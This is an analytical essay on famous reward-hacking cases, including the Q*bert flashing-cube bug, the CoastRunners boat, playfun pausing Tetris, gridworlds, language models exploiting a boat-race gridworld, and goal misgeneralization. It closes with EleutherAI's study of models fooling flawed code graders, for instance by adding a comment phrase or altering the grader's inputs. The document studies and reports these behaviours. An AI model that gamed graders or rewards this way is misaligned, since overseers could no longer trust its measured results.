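Newer software also lets researchers test what an exploit depends on. *JAXtari* (2026) offers modified versions of Atari games, including a Q\*bert without Coily. The first exploit is impossible in that version, so training the Freiburg algorithm on it would show whether the algorithm still finds the second. Researchers would first have to confirm that JAXtari's Q\*bert has the flashing-cube bug, perhaps by feeding it the inputs from a game that triggered the bug in the original.

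## Q*bert: reproduction on a real console and the search for the cause

The Verge's article about the flashing cubes, *A video game-playing AI beat Q\*bert* (2018), came out on 28 February. The same day, LS650 (2018) posted a link to it on AtariAge, a forum for people who still play the old consoles. Another member, jaybird3rd, wanted to know whether a person could get the same effect on a real Atari 2600, and it took a month to find out. The cause is still uncertain, and the most detailed explanation is one forum post from 2020.

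### Why players blamed the emulator

The Freiburg agent played on the Arcade Learning Environment's emulator, not on a console. In a second AtariAge thread, which mckafka99 (2018) started on 1 March, a member called stephena identified the emulator as an old version of Stella, probably from the 3.x series. An emulator that reproduces the hardware inaccurately can cause bugs that don't occur on the console.

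Atariboy, writing in LS650's thread, thought an emulator fault was the most likely explanation. The video shows the agent throwing away all but one of its lives by jumping off the bottom row, then completing the first level on the last life. Atariboy found it hard to believe that a program had learned to do this and had triggered something nobody had seen before. Atariboy was more familiar with emulation faults, having seen Battlezone carry on after the last life with an indestructible tank on one of the AtGames Flashback machines, which imitate old Atari consoles. In the comments on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs in the Code* (2018), Tempest_2084 also suspected the emulator, because experienced players had never come across the effect.

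Press reports added to the confusion. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* mentioned "an updated version of the game", and The Verge wrote of desktop ports. A port is a version of a game rewritten for a different machine. The Atari 2600 cartridge is a port of the arcade game, and the emulator ran that port's code on a modern computer. A bug in the port would also appear on the console, but a bug in the emulator would not. One anonymous Slashdot commenter confused the two and said the bug existed only in a bad port made for AI, "not the real version".

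The suspicion was still reasonable. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a fault in the same Atari test software stops an agent on its last life from progressing to the next level of another game, Montezuma's Revenge, which doesn't happen in the original game. The Q\*bert agent was also on its last life when the next level failed to start.

The first attempt by hand seemed to support the sceptics. On 1 March, R.Cade completed the level, tried to keep moving and couldn't. Other members suggested conditions that R.Cade might have missed. CapitanClassic thought the player might need to push the joystick in opposite directions at once. Some Atari tricks do require this, according to the Atari Compendium's *ATARI Easter egg list*, and players have to take a joystick apart to do it. Another member, carlsson, wondered whether being on the last life mattered.

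### Success on a console

On 28 March, Glen Sampson, posting as gsampson35, replied to R.Cade that someone had found the bug. Five days later, Sampson explained how to trigger it on a console. The player follows the program's pattern through the first level, pauses for a split second when the level ends, and then moves. Q\*bert can then hop, but only on the bottom two rows. Sampson also posted a video, and George Phillips linked to the point 86 seconds into it, just before the glitch begins.

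Reproducing the bug on a real console answers the main objection, that the emulator caused it. An Atari 2600 has no emulator, so the bug must come from the game's own code running on the real hardware. A video doesn't prove which machine was running the game, but Sampson also gave a method that anyone with the console and the cartridge can try.

The Atari Compendium credits Sampson and Scott Stilphen alongside the Freiburg group, and its entry gives details that are not in the paper. Q\*bert can climb higher if he jumps while the square under him is blue. He can return to the normal game by jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left. If he reaches the top, a black Coily appears, the graphics around the top of the pyramid become garbled, and the round resets.

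Sampson reproduced the exploit without the Freiburg code or the trained network, but copied the agent's route, so this wasn't a separate discovery. If Sampson's pattern included deliberately losing the spare lives, carlsson's question about the last life remains open.

Anyone trying this today should be able to use either Parker Brothers' cartridge or Atari's 1987 re-release, which has exactly the same program according to AtariProtos' *Q\*Bert*. But the site lists separate versions for the American (NTSC) and European (PAL) television standards. Their timing may differ, and Sampson doesn't say which version was in the console.

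### Why copying the exact moves failed

According to the Compendium, repeating the agent's exact moves does not reproduce the exploit. On both a real cartridge and console and the Stella emulator, a red Coily appears, the glitched round ends and the next round begins normally. The difference is a slight pause before the first jump after completing the level.

The Compendium doesn't explain why the agent succeeded with moves that fail for other players. The copy may have been less exact than it looked. A person working from a video can make the same hops in the same order but can't easily match their timing to the frame. If a hop comes slightly late, Coily can be at a different point in his movement. A viewer may also be unable to count the idle steps at the start of the agent's game.

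The old version of Stella could be responsible instead. The exact moves also failed when the Compendium's contributors tried them in Stella, so the difference is not simply between emulators and consoles, but the Compendium doesn't say which version they used. To test whether the version matters, someone could record the agent's inputs frame by frame and feed them to both an old and a current version. If only the old one produced the glitch, the emulator would have contributed to the agent's success even though the bug is in the game. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind.

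The bug was real, but a list of the agent's moves wasn't enough to reproduce it. A careful player could have copied every move, seen the red Coily and wrongly concluded that the emulator was to blame.

### Coily in a row that doesn't exist

Sampson had shown how to trigger the glitch but not what caused it. Phillips hoped that someone would look into the game's code, and in August 2018 another member, kisrael, suggested Thomas Jentzsch. Nobody posted an explanation until 25 July 2020, when ChildOfCv revived LS650's thread with a theory about the game's memory.

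The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, at addresses $80 to $FF, according to Retro Isle's *Combat Disassembly*. The dollar sign marks a hexadecimal (base 16) number, so $D0 is 208 in decimal. According to a reply in the AtariAge thread *What does the 128byte RAM contains when the game is running?*, the processor also uses this memory to store the address to return to after each subroutine. Unrelated values often end up side by side because there is so little room.

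This makes it dangerous for a program to write past the end of a list, a mistake called an out-of-range write. A program often stores similar values in consecutive bytes and finds the one it needs by counting from the start of the list. If a list has five entries and the program tries to write to the sixth, the Atari's processor does not stop it, and the new value overwrites the next byte, whatever that byte was for.

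ChildOfCv thinks this happens in Q\*bert. The game keeps a list of horizontal positions, which it uses to draw the objects coming down the pyramid. The byte right after the list, at $D0, holds the countdown for the bonus at the end of a level. If the list has one byte for each row, as the post seems to imply, its last entries look like this:

| Coily's row | Address for his position | Intended use of that address |
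|---|---|---|
| 5 | $CE | Position of an object in row 5 |
| 6, the bottom row | $CF | Position of an object in row 6 |
| 7, which doesn't exist | $D0 | Bonus countdown |

Coily should never be in row 7. ChildOfCv's explanation for how he gets there involves a counter that decreases as he moves. When the counter reaches 7, the game chooses his next square by checking where Q\*bert is. When it reaches 0, the game puts Coily on that square. Coily stays still while the counter is above 14, so the game freezes him at the end of a level by setting it to 32.

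The error occurs if the level ends when the count is between 7 and 0, after the game has chosen Coily's next square but before it has moved him there. The count restarts from 32 and passes 7 a second time, so the game moves his target one square further. When the count reaches 0, he jumps two squares at once. Players sometimes see the same double move after Q\*bert catches a green ball, which also freezes Coily.

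The agent completed the level with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above him. A normal move would have put Coily in row 6, but a double move would put him in row 7. From then on, the game would keep writing Coily's horizontal position over the bonus countdown. The countdown would never reach zero, so the level would never end.

The theory explains several odd features of the glitch. Coily is missing because row 7 is off the screen. He can't come back because the game has no vertical position for that row that it can compare with Q\*bert's. His noise continues because the game plays it when he chooses a square, not when he moves.

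The theory may also explain the pause, which ChildOfCv doesn't discuss. The game checks where Q\*bert is when it chooses Coily's second square. If Q\*bert has already jumped up a row, the game might send Coily up instead of down, and Coily would stay on the pyramid. Waiting briefly on the bottom row would prevent this. The theory does less to explain why a red Coily ends the round or why Q\*bert can climb only from blue squares.

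The scoring rate provides another way to check it. Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1988) lists a bonus of 3,100 points for every completed round. The agent's score rose by an average of about 600 points a second, and at that rate a bonus of 3,100 would take about five seconds to add. Timing a normal bonus with a stopwatch would show whether the score rises equally fast then. If it does, the glitch is probably the same bonus repeating without end, and a score of nearly a million would equal the bonuses for more than 300 completed rounds.

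### How to test the theory

ChildOfCv called the explanation "just a theory" and had not yet reproduced the glitch on a system that displays the memory. At the end of the post, ChildOfCv asked for a save state made during the glitch. No confirmation seems to have appeared since. There also appears to be no public disassembly of the game, which would translate its code into readable instructions and show how the program uses $D0.

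Newer software should make the test fairly easy. The tool in JAXAtari's *RAMStateDeltas* displays all 128 bytes of an Atari game's memory and highlights the ones that change at each step. A researcher could run the Freiburg policy until it triggers the bug, or follow Sampson's method in an emulator, and watch the byte at $D0. The byte should fall to zero after a normal level, but during the glitch it should keep returning to a value that matches Coily's horizontal position.

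Watching the byte wouldn't prove that it causes the glitch, so the next step would be to alter it. *OCAtari* (2023) introduced software that lets researchers change an Atari game's memory during play. If they set $D0 to zero during the glitch and stopped the game from overwriting it, the level should end. They could also complete an ordinary level and keep resetting the countdown so that it never ran out. If the cubes then flashed and the score kept rising while Coily was far from row 7, that would be strong evidence that the countdown is responsible. They would still need to show that Coily's position overwrites the countdown in the agent's games.

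A save state from just before the level ends would help anyone trying to reproduce the Q*bert bug. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the five frames leading up to a different scoring bug, in Montezuma's Revenge, and identifies the jump that triggers it.

### What players already knew

The BBC reported that no human player was believed to have found either trick. The Verge wrote more cautiously that no human seemed to have discovered the flashing-cube exploit. Leswing, in *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game*, went further and said the program had broken the game "in a way no human ever has".

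The BBC's claim is almost certainly wrong about the trick of luring Coily off the pyramid. The Compendium lists a very similar trick, credited to Tom E. Swingle, in which the player jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind and doesn't lose a life. The agent's version requires a jump to the left, from the left block near the top. On 2 March 2018, FujiSkunk described Swingle's version in mckafka99's thread, apparently from long experience, and said it works every time.

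Swingle's discovery is hard to date because the Compendium gives no year. Its policy is to credit only the earliest known published account of a trick, which suggests that Swingle published one somewhere. Other players may have known the trick earlier without publishing it. An archived copy of the Compendium's page from before February 2018 would show whether the credit predates the Freiburg paper.

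Chrabaszcz and colleagues first wrote that the agent loses a life but earns enough points for another. According to the Parker Brothers manual, luring Coily off the pyramid is worth 500 points, but extra lives come from completing rounds, the first after five rounds and then one for every four. An agent that never leaves the first pyramid can't earn any. The manual therefore supports the players' account that the game doesn't count the death.

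(The Compendium also says that Swingle's trick can roll the score counter over at 100,000 points. This is hard to reconcile with the agent's score of nearly a million, because the test software would normally register a large loss at each rollover. The video of the flashing cubes should show whether the counter goes past 99,999.)

The flashing cubes are a harder case. Two AtariAge members thought they had seen the effect on the console years before. Mr SQL remembered it happening once but didn't know how. FujiSkunk said it had happened often enough to recognize as a bug, but never consistently. It seemed to require moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, probably with Coily still on the board. FujiSkunk usually ended up jumping off the bottom of the pyramid before benefiting from the glitch, and never noticed any extra points.

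These recollections are weak evidence because both members wrote after the news had spread, and people can easily fit an old, vague memory to a new video. Neither offered a recording or anything written at the time. FujiSkunk also remembered the next level starting in a radically different colour, which isn't in the other descriptions and might have been a separate bug.

But FujiSkunk's account has details that would have been hard to get from the news reports. FujiSkunk mentioned the joystick and the end-of-level bonus almost a month before Sampson reported triggering the glitch by moving just after the level ends. More than two years later, ChildOfCv's theory relied on the same bonus and on Coily being present. FujiSkunk could have guessed some of this from the video, and ChildOfCv may have read the post. Even so, FujiSkunk seems more likely to have experienced the glitch than to have imagined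 it.

The fact that some players had never seen the glitch is weak evidence that nobody had. If it requires Coily in the right place and a jump at the right moment, someone could play for years without meeting it, and a player who did trigger it would probably die within seconds. A few people had probably seen the glitch before 2018. The agent's discovery was new in a more limited sense, because there is no evidence that anyone before then knew how to trigger the glitch reliably or had used it to run up a score.

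### What Warren Davis could say about it

The best-known expert comment came from Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade game. After the AI researcher Miles Brundage shared the finding on Twitter, the Wired reporter Tom Simonite tagged Davis and asked about the bug. Davis replied that it "certainly doesn't look right" but probably wouldn't happen in the arcade version.

Davis had not worked on the Atari 2600 port. AtariProtos credits the programming to Dave Hampton and the graphics to Tom Sloper. Knight's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reported that Davis couldn't say much about any port, and the BBC noted that he didn't know the code. Silicon UK's *'Evolutionary' AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* still said that one of the game's original developers had "confirmed" that the agent seemed to have found something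 unintended.

That reads too much into the remark. Davis knew how Q\*bert was supposed to play and could see, as most players could, that flashing cubes and endless points weren't part of it. But Davis had no special knowledge of whether the fault lay in the port or the emulator, which people were arguing about at the time. Hampton would have been a better person to ask, and might still remember what the game stores at $D0, but doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the bug.

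## How lists and later accounts changed the three stories

Most readers now meet the three stories in lists, databases and teaching material. Summarising Murphy's 22 pages in a sentence means leaving things out, and much of this shortening is harmless. The changes that matter more alter the mechanism (how the program worked or what earned it a reward) or the evidence, such as how often the behaviour occurred, in what setting, or whether people already knew about it.

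### CoastRunners and the shaping reward

*Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, shortens the CoastRunners story. It describes an RL agent that circles and hits the same targets instead of finishing the race, and links to OpenAI's post and the video. It leaves out the 20 percent margin over human players, but this matters little because nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure.

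In their 2020 article for DeepMind, Krakovna and colleagues described the reward differently. They wrote that the agent "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the race track", and that this changed the optimal policy to going in circles. A shaping reward is a bonus that designers add to the main reward to make learning easier, since an agent rewarded only at the finish line may never get there by chance. But OpenAI mentions only the game's own score, not a main reward for finishing or an added bonus.

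The list includes a real case of the mistake that the DeepMind article describes. In 1998, Randlov and Alstrom trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Suppose each circle takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres farther away. If the program gets a point for each metre closer, it earns 40 points a circle for as long as it keeps going. If it also loses a point for each metre farther away, circling earns nothing.

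That repair is a simple case of potential-based shaping, the kind that Krakovna and colleagues exempt from their warning. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal. For moving from *s* to the next situation *s′*, the agent gets

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the bonuses around a closed loop add up to zero because the sum adds and subtracts each situation's number once. The agent can then gain by circling only if the main reward pays for it.

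The same repair would not have worked for CoastRunners as OpenAI describes it. Removing a shaping reward leaves the main reward in place, though the agent may learn more slowly. Unless CoastRunners also gives a bonus for finishing, removing the points for targets would leave the agent with nothing to learn from, so OpenAI would have needed a new measure of progress.

The two mistakes also require different precautions. Designers who add a bonus can work out from their own formula whether going in circles earns reward, but those who borrow a game's score have to study the game first to see whether a player can collect points without doing the task.

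The game's makers may have laid out the targets to guide players around the course, in which case the points work rather like shaping for a human player. Krakovna and colleagues' broader conclusion, that the fault lay in the specification and not in the learning algorithm, doesn't depend on the word "shaping". But "was given" suggests that someone at OpenAI added the reward. The boat example would have fitted better later in their article, where they discuss false assumptions that designers build into a task.

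Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a 2025 handout for a textbook on value alignment, correctly presents the built-in score as a proxy for winning and asks students whether the experimenters could have rewarded finishing directly. It also mistakenly calls CoastRunners "an Atari boat racing game". This doesn't affect the lesson, but a student who wanted to check the story would look for an Atari game instead of a Flash game. In *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, the boat collects "powerups". The word is slightly misleading, because in many games a power-up makes the player faster or stronger and isn't worth any points, but the paper mentions the boat only in passing.

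### A research experiment labelled "post-deployment"

The boat also appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, which wrongly gives the timing as "Post-deployment". OpenAI's post describes an agent that the company trained on a game from an internal benchmark, and there is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI used it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, correctly places the boat among examples from "research settings".

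The database includes the label in a set of classifications marked "Machine-Classified", so a program presumably chose it. The notice helps people who read the page, but is less helpful to anyone who downloads the data and counts the post-deployment incidents. Misclassifying CoastRunners alone would hardly change the total, but the count could be quite inaccurate if the classifier often mistakes experiments for deployed products.

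The same machine-made set of classifications puts the boat under AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, but the boat pursued the score that OpenAI had chosen for it. Another set on the page labels the problem "Specification", which fits much better.

The entry's summary line, prefaced by the word "Alleged", reads "OpenAI developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI." It appears to be a template with the company's name filled in twice. Nobody seems to have alleged any harm. The only report attached is OpenAI's own post, in which the company calls the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game. The entry also has two dates, 21 and 22 December 2016. OpenAI published its post on the 21st, and the agent must have started circling before then.

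The AI Incident Database helpfully shows the number of reports for its entry, which is one, so readers can see that the entry rests entirely on the company's own account.

### Whether playfun learned to pause Tetris

The Tetris entry in Krakovna's list reads "PlayFun algorithm pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing". This describes the effect accurately, without calling the program a reinforcement learner or saying that it learned anything. Only "to avoid losing" is slightly misleading, because playfun had no representation of a loss and only favoured numbers that went up.

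According to other summaries, the AI learned to pause when it was about to lose. Murphy distinguished learning from searching when he described the system for his conference talk. Learnfun does the learning and finishes before playfun makes its first move.

Playfun adapts during a run, but it found the pause by searching. It would have to find the pause again in a new run, whereas an RL agent that had learned to pause would keep that behavior in its next game. "Learned" is therefore a loose word here, though not a serious mistake.

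Calling playfun a reinforcement learner is more serious. Playfun trains no policy, and its measure of progress came from Murphy's recording, not from a reward. A reader who takes playfun for an RL agent may suppose that somebody rewarded it for staying alive and could have fixed the problem by changing the reward. Murphy would have had to change the recording, the way learnfun interprets it, or the search. (Some RL systems also plan ahead with a model of the game, much as playfun does with its emulator. But the resemblance doesn't mean that anyone trained playfun by reward.)

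The mistake may come from how people define reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking*, a spring 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois, Hasegawa-Johnson explains it as something an AI trained with RL may do, then sends students to Krakovna's list for entertaining examples. The lecture doesn't describe any of the three cases, so it gets nothing wrong about them, but a student who follows the link could reasonably assume that every program on the list is an RL agent. The post that introduced the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, is clearer on this point because it explicitly includes evolutionary algorithms.

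Playfun arguably has more in common with evolutionary programs, since it discards its worst futures and makes altered copies of its best. But *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the best-known collection of stories about such programs, doesn't include it. The organizers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, so the Tetris story may never have been submitted. The collection also leaves out CoastRunners, as one would expect for an RL agent.

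### Q\*bert: the extra life, the first level and the missing failures

Lehman and colleagues include both Q\*bert exploits. Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among the collection's co-authors, so it is closer to a second account from Freiburg than to a retelling. The collection gives the same explanation as the later conference paper for the trick of luring Coily off the pyramid, which is that the game doesn't count a lost life.

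Krakovna's list was introduced with a promise to keep it "comprehensive and up-to-date", but in 2024 it still had the preprint's explanation that the trick earned "enough points for an extra life". The entry matches the source it cites, and the error originated with the Freiburg researchers. But a dozen other entries credit Lehman and colleagues, so the list's maintainers already had a source with the correction.

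The BBC got the same exploit wrong in a different way. It reported that the program kept tempting Q\*bert to kill himself, but the program lured Coily.

The list quotes the preprint's account of the flashing cubes but unfortunately leaves out two sentences. It skips the one in which the agent completes the first level, without marking the gap, and stops just before the one reporting that 22 of 30 test games ended with a low score.

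Leaving out the completed level makes it easier to misunderstand how the exploit works. Some summaries now describe the Q\*bert programs as having declined to clear levels and found two novel ways to collect points from a single level. "Declined" is reasonable for the Coily trick, in which the agent stops working on the level, but wrong for the flashing cubes, because the agent has to clear the first level before the bug can appear.

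The word "novel" comes from the preprint, where Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed "novel solutions that exploit the game design" among their contributions. They may have meant that no AI system had found these solutions before. If the claim includes human players, it is wrong about the Coily trick, according to a later account that Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored. It is also doubtful for the flashing cubes, which a few players may have seen years earlier.

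Because the list omits 22 games, anyone who reads only that would assume the policy scores close to a million whenever it plays. Lehman and colleagues also leave out the failures, and write that the exploit raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. The older figure is probably an average over many games, as is usual in Atari research, while the new one comes from the policy's best games. The policy's average of 263,242 would be a fairer comparison, and it is still about eleven times the old record.

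Short accounts did not need to drop the caveat that the results were not consistent across all the evaluation runs. CIO Dive, a business technology site, included it in a short news brief in 2018.

Lehman and colleagues also report a detail that isn't in the preprint, that Q\*bert's score counter goes up to only 99,999 and rolled over many times during the exploit. Since the agent's total still came close to a million, the test software must have corrected for the rollovers or read more digits from memory than the counter shows. Checking the part of its code that reads the score would settle which it did.

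### Where a reader could catch the errors

The table sorts the main changes and gives the easiest way to check each one.

| Later version | Kind of change | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The boat collects power-ups | Harmless | The video or OpenAI's post |
| The boat received a shaping reward | Mechanism | OpenAI's post only |
| CoastRunners is an Atari game | Evidence (wrong platform) | The video, which looks nothing like an Atari 2600 game |
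| The boat was a deployed system | Evidence | OpenAI's post only |
| Playfun was a reinforcement learner | Mechanism | Murphy's paper or the source code |
| Q\*bert's agent earns back a lost life | Mechanism | The lives shown in the video |
| Both Q\*bert programs declined to clear levels | Mechanism | The flashing-cube video or the preprint |
| The flashing-cube policy always works | Evidence | The preprint, the README or the released policy |
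| Both Q\*bert exploits were new | Evidence | Players' records from before 2018 |

Videos are most useful for catching errors about what happened on screen. They don't help with the shaping reward, because the boat would circle the same way whether its points came from the game or from a bonus OpenAI had added. The training code would show which it was, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have released it. The code for playfun is public, and anyone who can read C++ can confirm that it searches for moves and doesn't train a policy.

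The lost life in Q\*bert is the awkward case because the list and the preprint agree on it, and a careful reader who compared them would probably stop there. The video is the better check, if the lives are legible, because it shows what happened in the game rather than what the group first thought had happened.

No one could tell from the Freiburg group's releases whether its exploits were new, because that depends on what other people had already seen. For the Coily trick, searching the players' own websites would have been more useful than rereading the paper.

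## Recorded traces and purpose-built environments: making such results repeatable

Researchers who find an exploit can make it easier to check by publishing a replayable record of every run. They can also build a small environment in which anyone can reproduce the failure and measure how often it happens.

### Recording only the actions

Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss, in *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, proposed publishing "minimal traces" of RL experiments. A full log records the agent's observation, action and reward at every step. A minimal trace keeps only the actions, the starting state and the environment's settings, including the seed for its random numbers. Others can check a result by replaying the actions in a deterministic environment with the same settings, which recovers the observations and rewards.

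Playfun's input recordings do the same for a single run. The Leiden group's software records every episode of training, and researchers only have to wrap it around an environment written for OpenAI's Gym. The group tested it on eleven environments, training an agent for a million steps in each. These are four of the results:

| Environment | Full log | Minimal trace | Training time | Replay time |
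|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, from screen images | 94,642 MB | 7.5 MB | 5,319 s | 321 s |
| Breakout, from console memory | 758 MB | 8.3 MB | 2,859 s | 640 s |
| CartPole, balancing a pole | 452 MB | 8.5 MB | 1,907 s | 13 s |
| BipedalWalker, a walking robot | 531 MB | 182 MB | 2,241 s | 15 s |

The savings depend on how much larger the observations are than the actions. A Pong screen takes 100,800 bytes, while the action is a single number. The walking robot observes only 24 numbers and outputs several at each step, so its trace is still a third the size of the full log.

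BipedalWalker was also not fully deterministic. Rounding errors changed the result in 5 of 100 replays, while the other environments had no failures. A mismatch therefore does not prove that somebody made up the data, and researchers should replay their own traces before releasing them.

With a trace, a reader can calculate figures that the researchers left out, such as the median when a paper gives only the mean. This would have been useful for Q\*bert, where the Freiburg group published averages that don't show that a few scores were enormous. The group's 30 test games had at most 25,000 decisions each, so recording them all at one byte per decision would have taken less than a megabyte.

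Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues acknowledge that a trace, like any input recording, can't show who or what chose the actions. Releasing the trained network as well would help, because a checker could feed it the replayed observations and see whether it outputs the recorded actions.

### What a trace would have shown about the boat

If OpenAI had released a trace of the CoastRunners agent's training, outsiders could have seen the score of every episode and when the agent began staying in the lagoon. The trace would also have shown how long the targets took to reappear and what ended an episode. If the agent ever finished a race early in training, that episode's score would have shown roughly how many points racing earns.

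Checking the 20 percent margin would also have required recordings of the human players. OpenAI would have needed to release a trace for each agent it trained so that readers could count how many ended up in the lagoon.

Lag in Universe varied, so an exact replay would have required a Flash player that waited for the agent before drawing each frame. OpenAI would also have had to keep any random numbers in the game the same from run to run.

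### A boat race on eight squares

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a simplified version of the CoastRunners problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A boat moves one square at a time around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction earns 3 points, every step costs 1 point, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

The designers want the boat to complete laps as fast as possible. They measure this with a hidden score that the agent never receives, which is its clockwise movement minus its counter-clockwise movement. The rules are simple enough to work out what different behaviours earn:

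| Behaviour over 100 steps | Visible reward | Net clockwise steps |
|---|---|---|
| Racing clockwise | 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 | 100 |
| Stepping on and off one arrow square | 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 | 0 |
| Pushing against a wall | −100 | 0 |

Every second square has an arrow, so a racing boat earns 3 points every two steps. A boat that keeps backing out of an arrow square and re-entering it earns the same points at the same times, so discounting doesn't favour either behaviour.

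Leike and colleagues trained two standard RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect a high visible reward by going back and forth instead of completing the race. Racing gives the same visible reward, so the agents probably settled on going back and forth because it is easier to find. It requires the right move in only two squares, while a lap requires it in all eight.

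The group ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, because A2C's training sometimes collapses. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the published curves therefore don't show how often a randomly chosen run ends in the exploit.

Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward isn't potential-based. They are right, but a potential-based reward would not be enough, because the bonuses would then cancel out over a full lap as well as when the boat goes back and forth. A simpler repair would be to subtract 3 points whenever the boat backs out of an arrow square. Racing would still earn 50 points, and going back and forth would earn −100.

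The gridworld is a model of the CoastRunners failure and can't confirm what OpenAI reported about the original. Its designers already knew about the exploit and built a track that allows it. The gridworld has no lagoon, no respawn time and no human average to beat. OpenAI also says that circling scores more than racing in CoastRunners, whereas in the gridworld they score the same.

The gridworld does show that ordinary RL agents readily fall into this kind of trap. Other people can also check it, because the code is public and the environment needs no Flash player. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that agents trained with PPO, another RL algorithm, on only the visible reward discover the exploit by themselves. That is more independent support than the original boat result has had in ten years, although the paper doesn't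 give the number of such agents.

### Language models on the same track

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text so that language models could play them. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the goal or the reward. They tested each model over 100 episodes with five random seeds and shortened the episodes to 50 steps, which halves the highest possible scores. The first two rows below follow from the rules, and the others are their results.

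| Player | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect racing | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect back-and-forth | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after RL training | about 22 | about 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe GPT-5-mini as locked into the exploit, and in the episode they illustrate, it moves back and forth between two squares from about step 36. But on average it earned less than half the visible reward of the model that raced. Since nobody had told it about the reward, confusion seems to explain its behavior at least as well as exploitation does. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which they also describe as exploiting the game, did badly on both measures.

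The smaller models trained on the visible reward are a much clearer case. They earned nearly all the available points but made almost no progress around the track. Before training, they had scored near the bottom on both measures, so the gap came from the training. A short clip of GPT-5-mini going back and forth could look identical to one of a trained model doing the same, so both scores are needed to distinguish them.

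Çağatan and Zhao also checked whether the models didn't know what to do. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The missing instruction therefore explained much of its failure, though the model still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had received no such instruction.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

The CoastRunners boat did well on a flawed reward, but a program can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) set out to demonstrate it, as the CoastRunners clip had demonstrated the problem of misspecified rewards.

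Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. Because the agent scores poorly on the reward it trained on, this isn't an exploit like those in the boat race and Q\*bert.

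A video of an agent running past a coin leaves several explanations open, and Langosco and colleagues tested some of them:

- An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. They estimated how often by making the coin invisible. The ordinary agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this, so it may not have ignored it completely.
- The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end instead of simply moving right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there.
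- They varied how often the coin was in a random place during training. Doing this in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the problem.

They released videos, the modified games and the training code. One training run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so a student with some cloud credit could afford one.

Other researchers have made use of this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had already trained to find cheese in a maze, instead of training a new one.

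Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that always moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 percent, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was looking for coins. With so many levels the gap isn't due to chance, but the trained agent may just have been better at staying alive. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

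Armstrong and colleagues note that their success rate differs considerably from the earlier paper's, and that one of that paper's authors attributed this to a different baseline. They report that their algorithm, ACE, raised the rate to 71.70 percent. Outsiders can rerun the failure, but they can't rerun ACE because it is proprietary.

### Coding problems with two graders

In coding tasks, researchers can measure exploits by grading each answer twice. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader that a program can fool, and a secure grader checks the same answers. An answer that passes the flawed grader but fails the secure one counts as a possible exploit. The easiest exploits only require adding a particular phrase as a comment, while harder ones involve changing the inputs the grader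 uses to calculate the right answers.

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, found that its Qwen 3 models learned these tricks very slowly, if at all, during RL training unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The group had expected the models to learn them. Some of the apparent exploits were honest answers with bugs that the flawed grader missed because it ran too few tests.

The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time, but unprompted, GPT-OSS did so in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. EleutherAI also published its negative results, which matters because a collection of striking clips would leave out models that failed to cheat.

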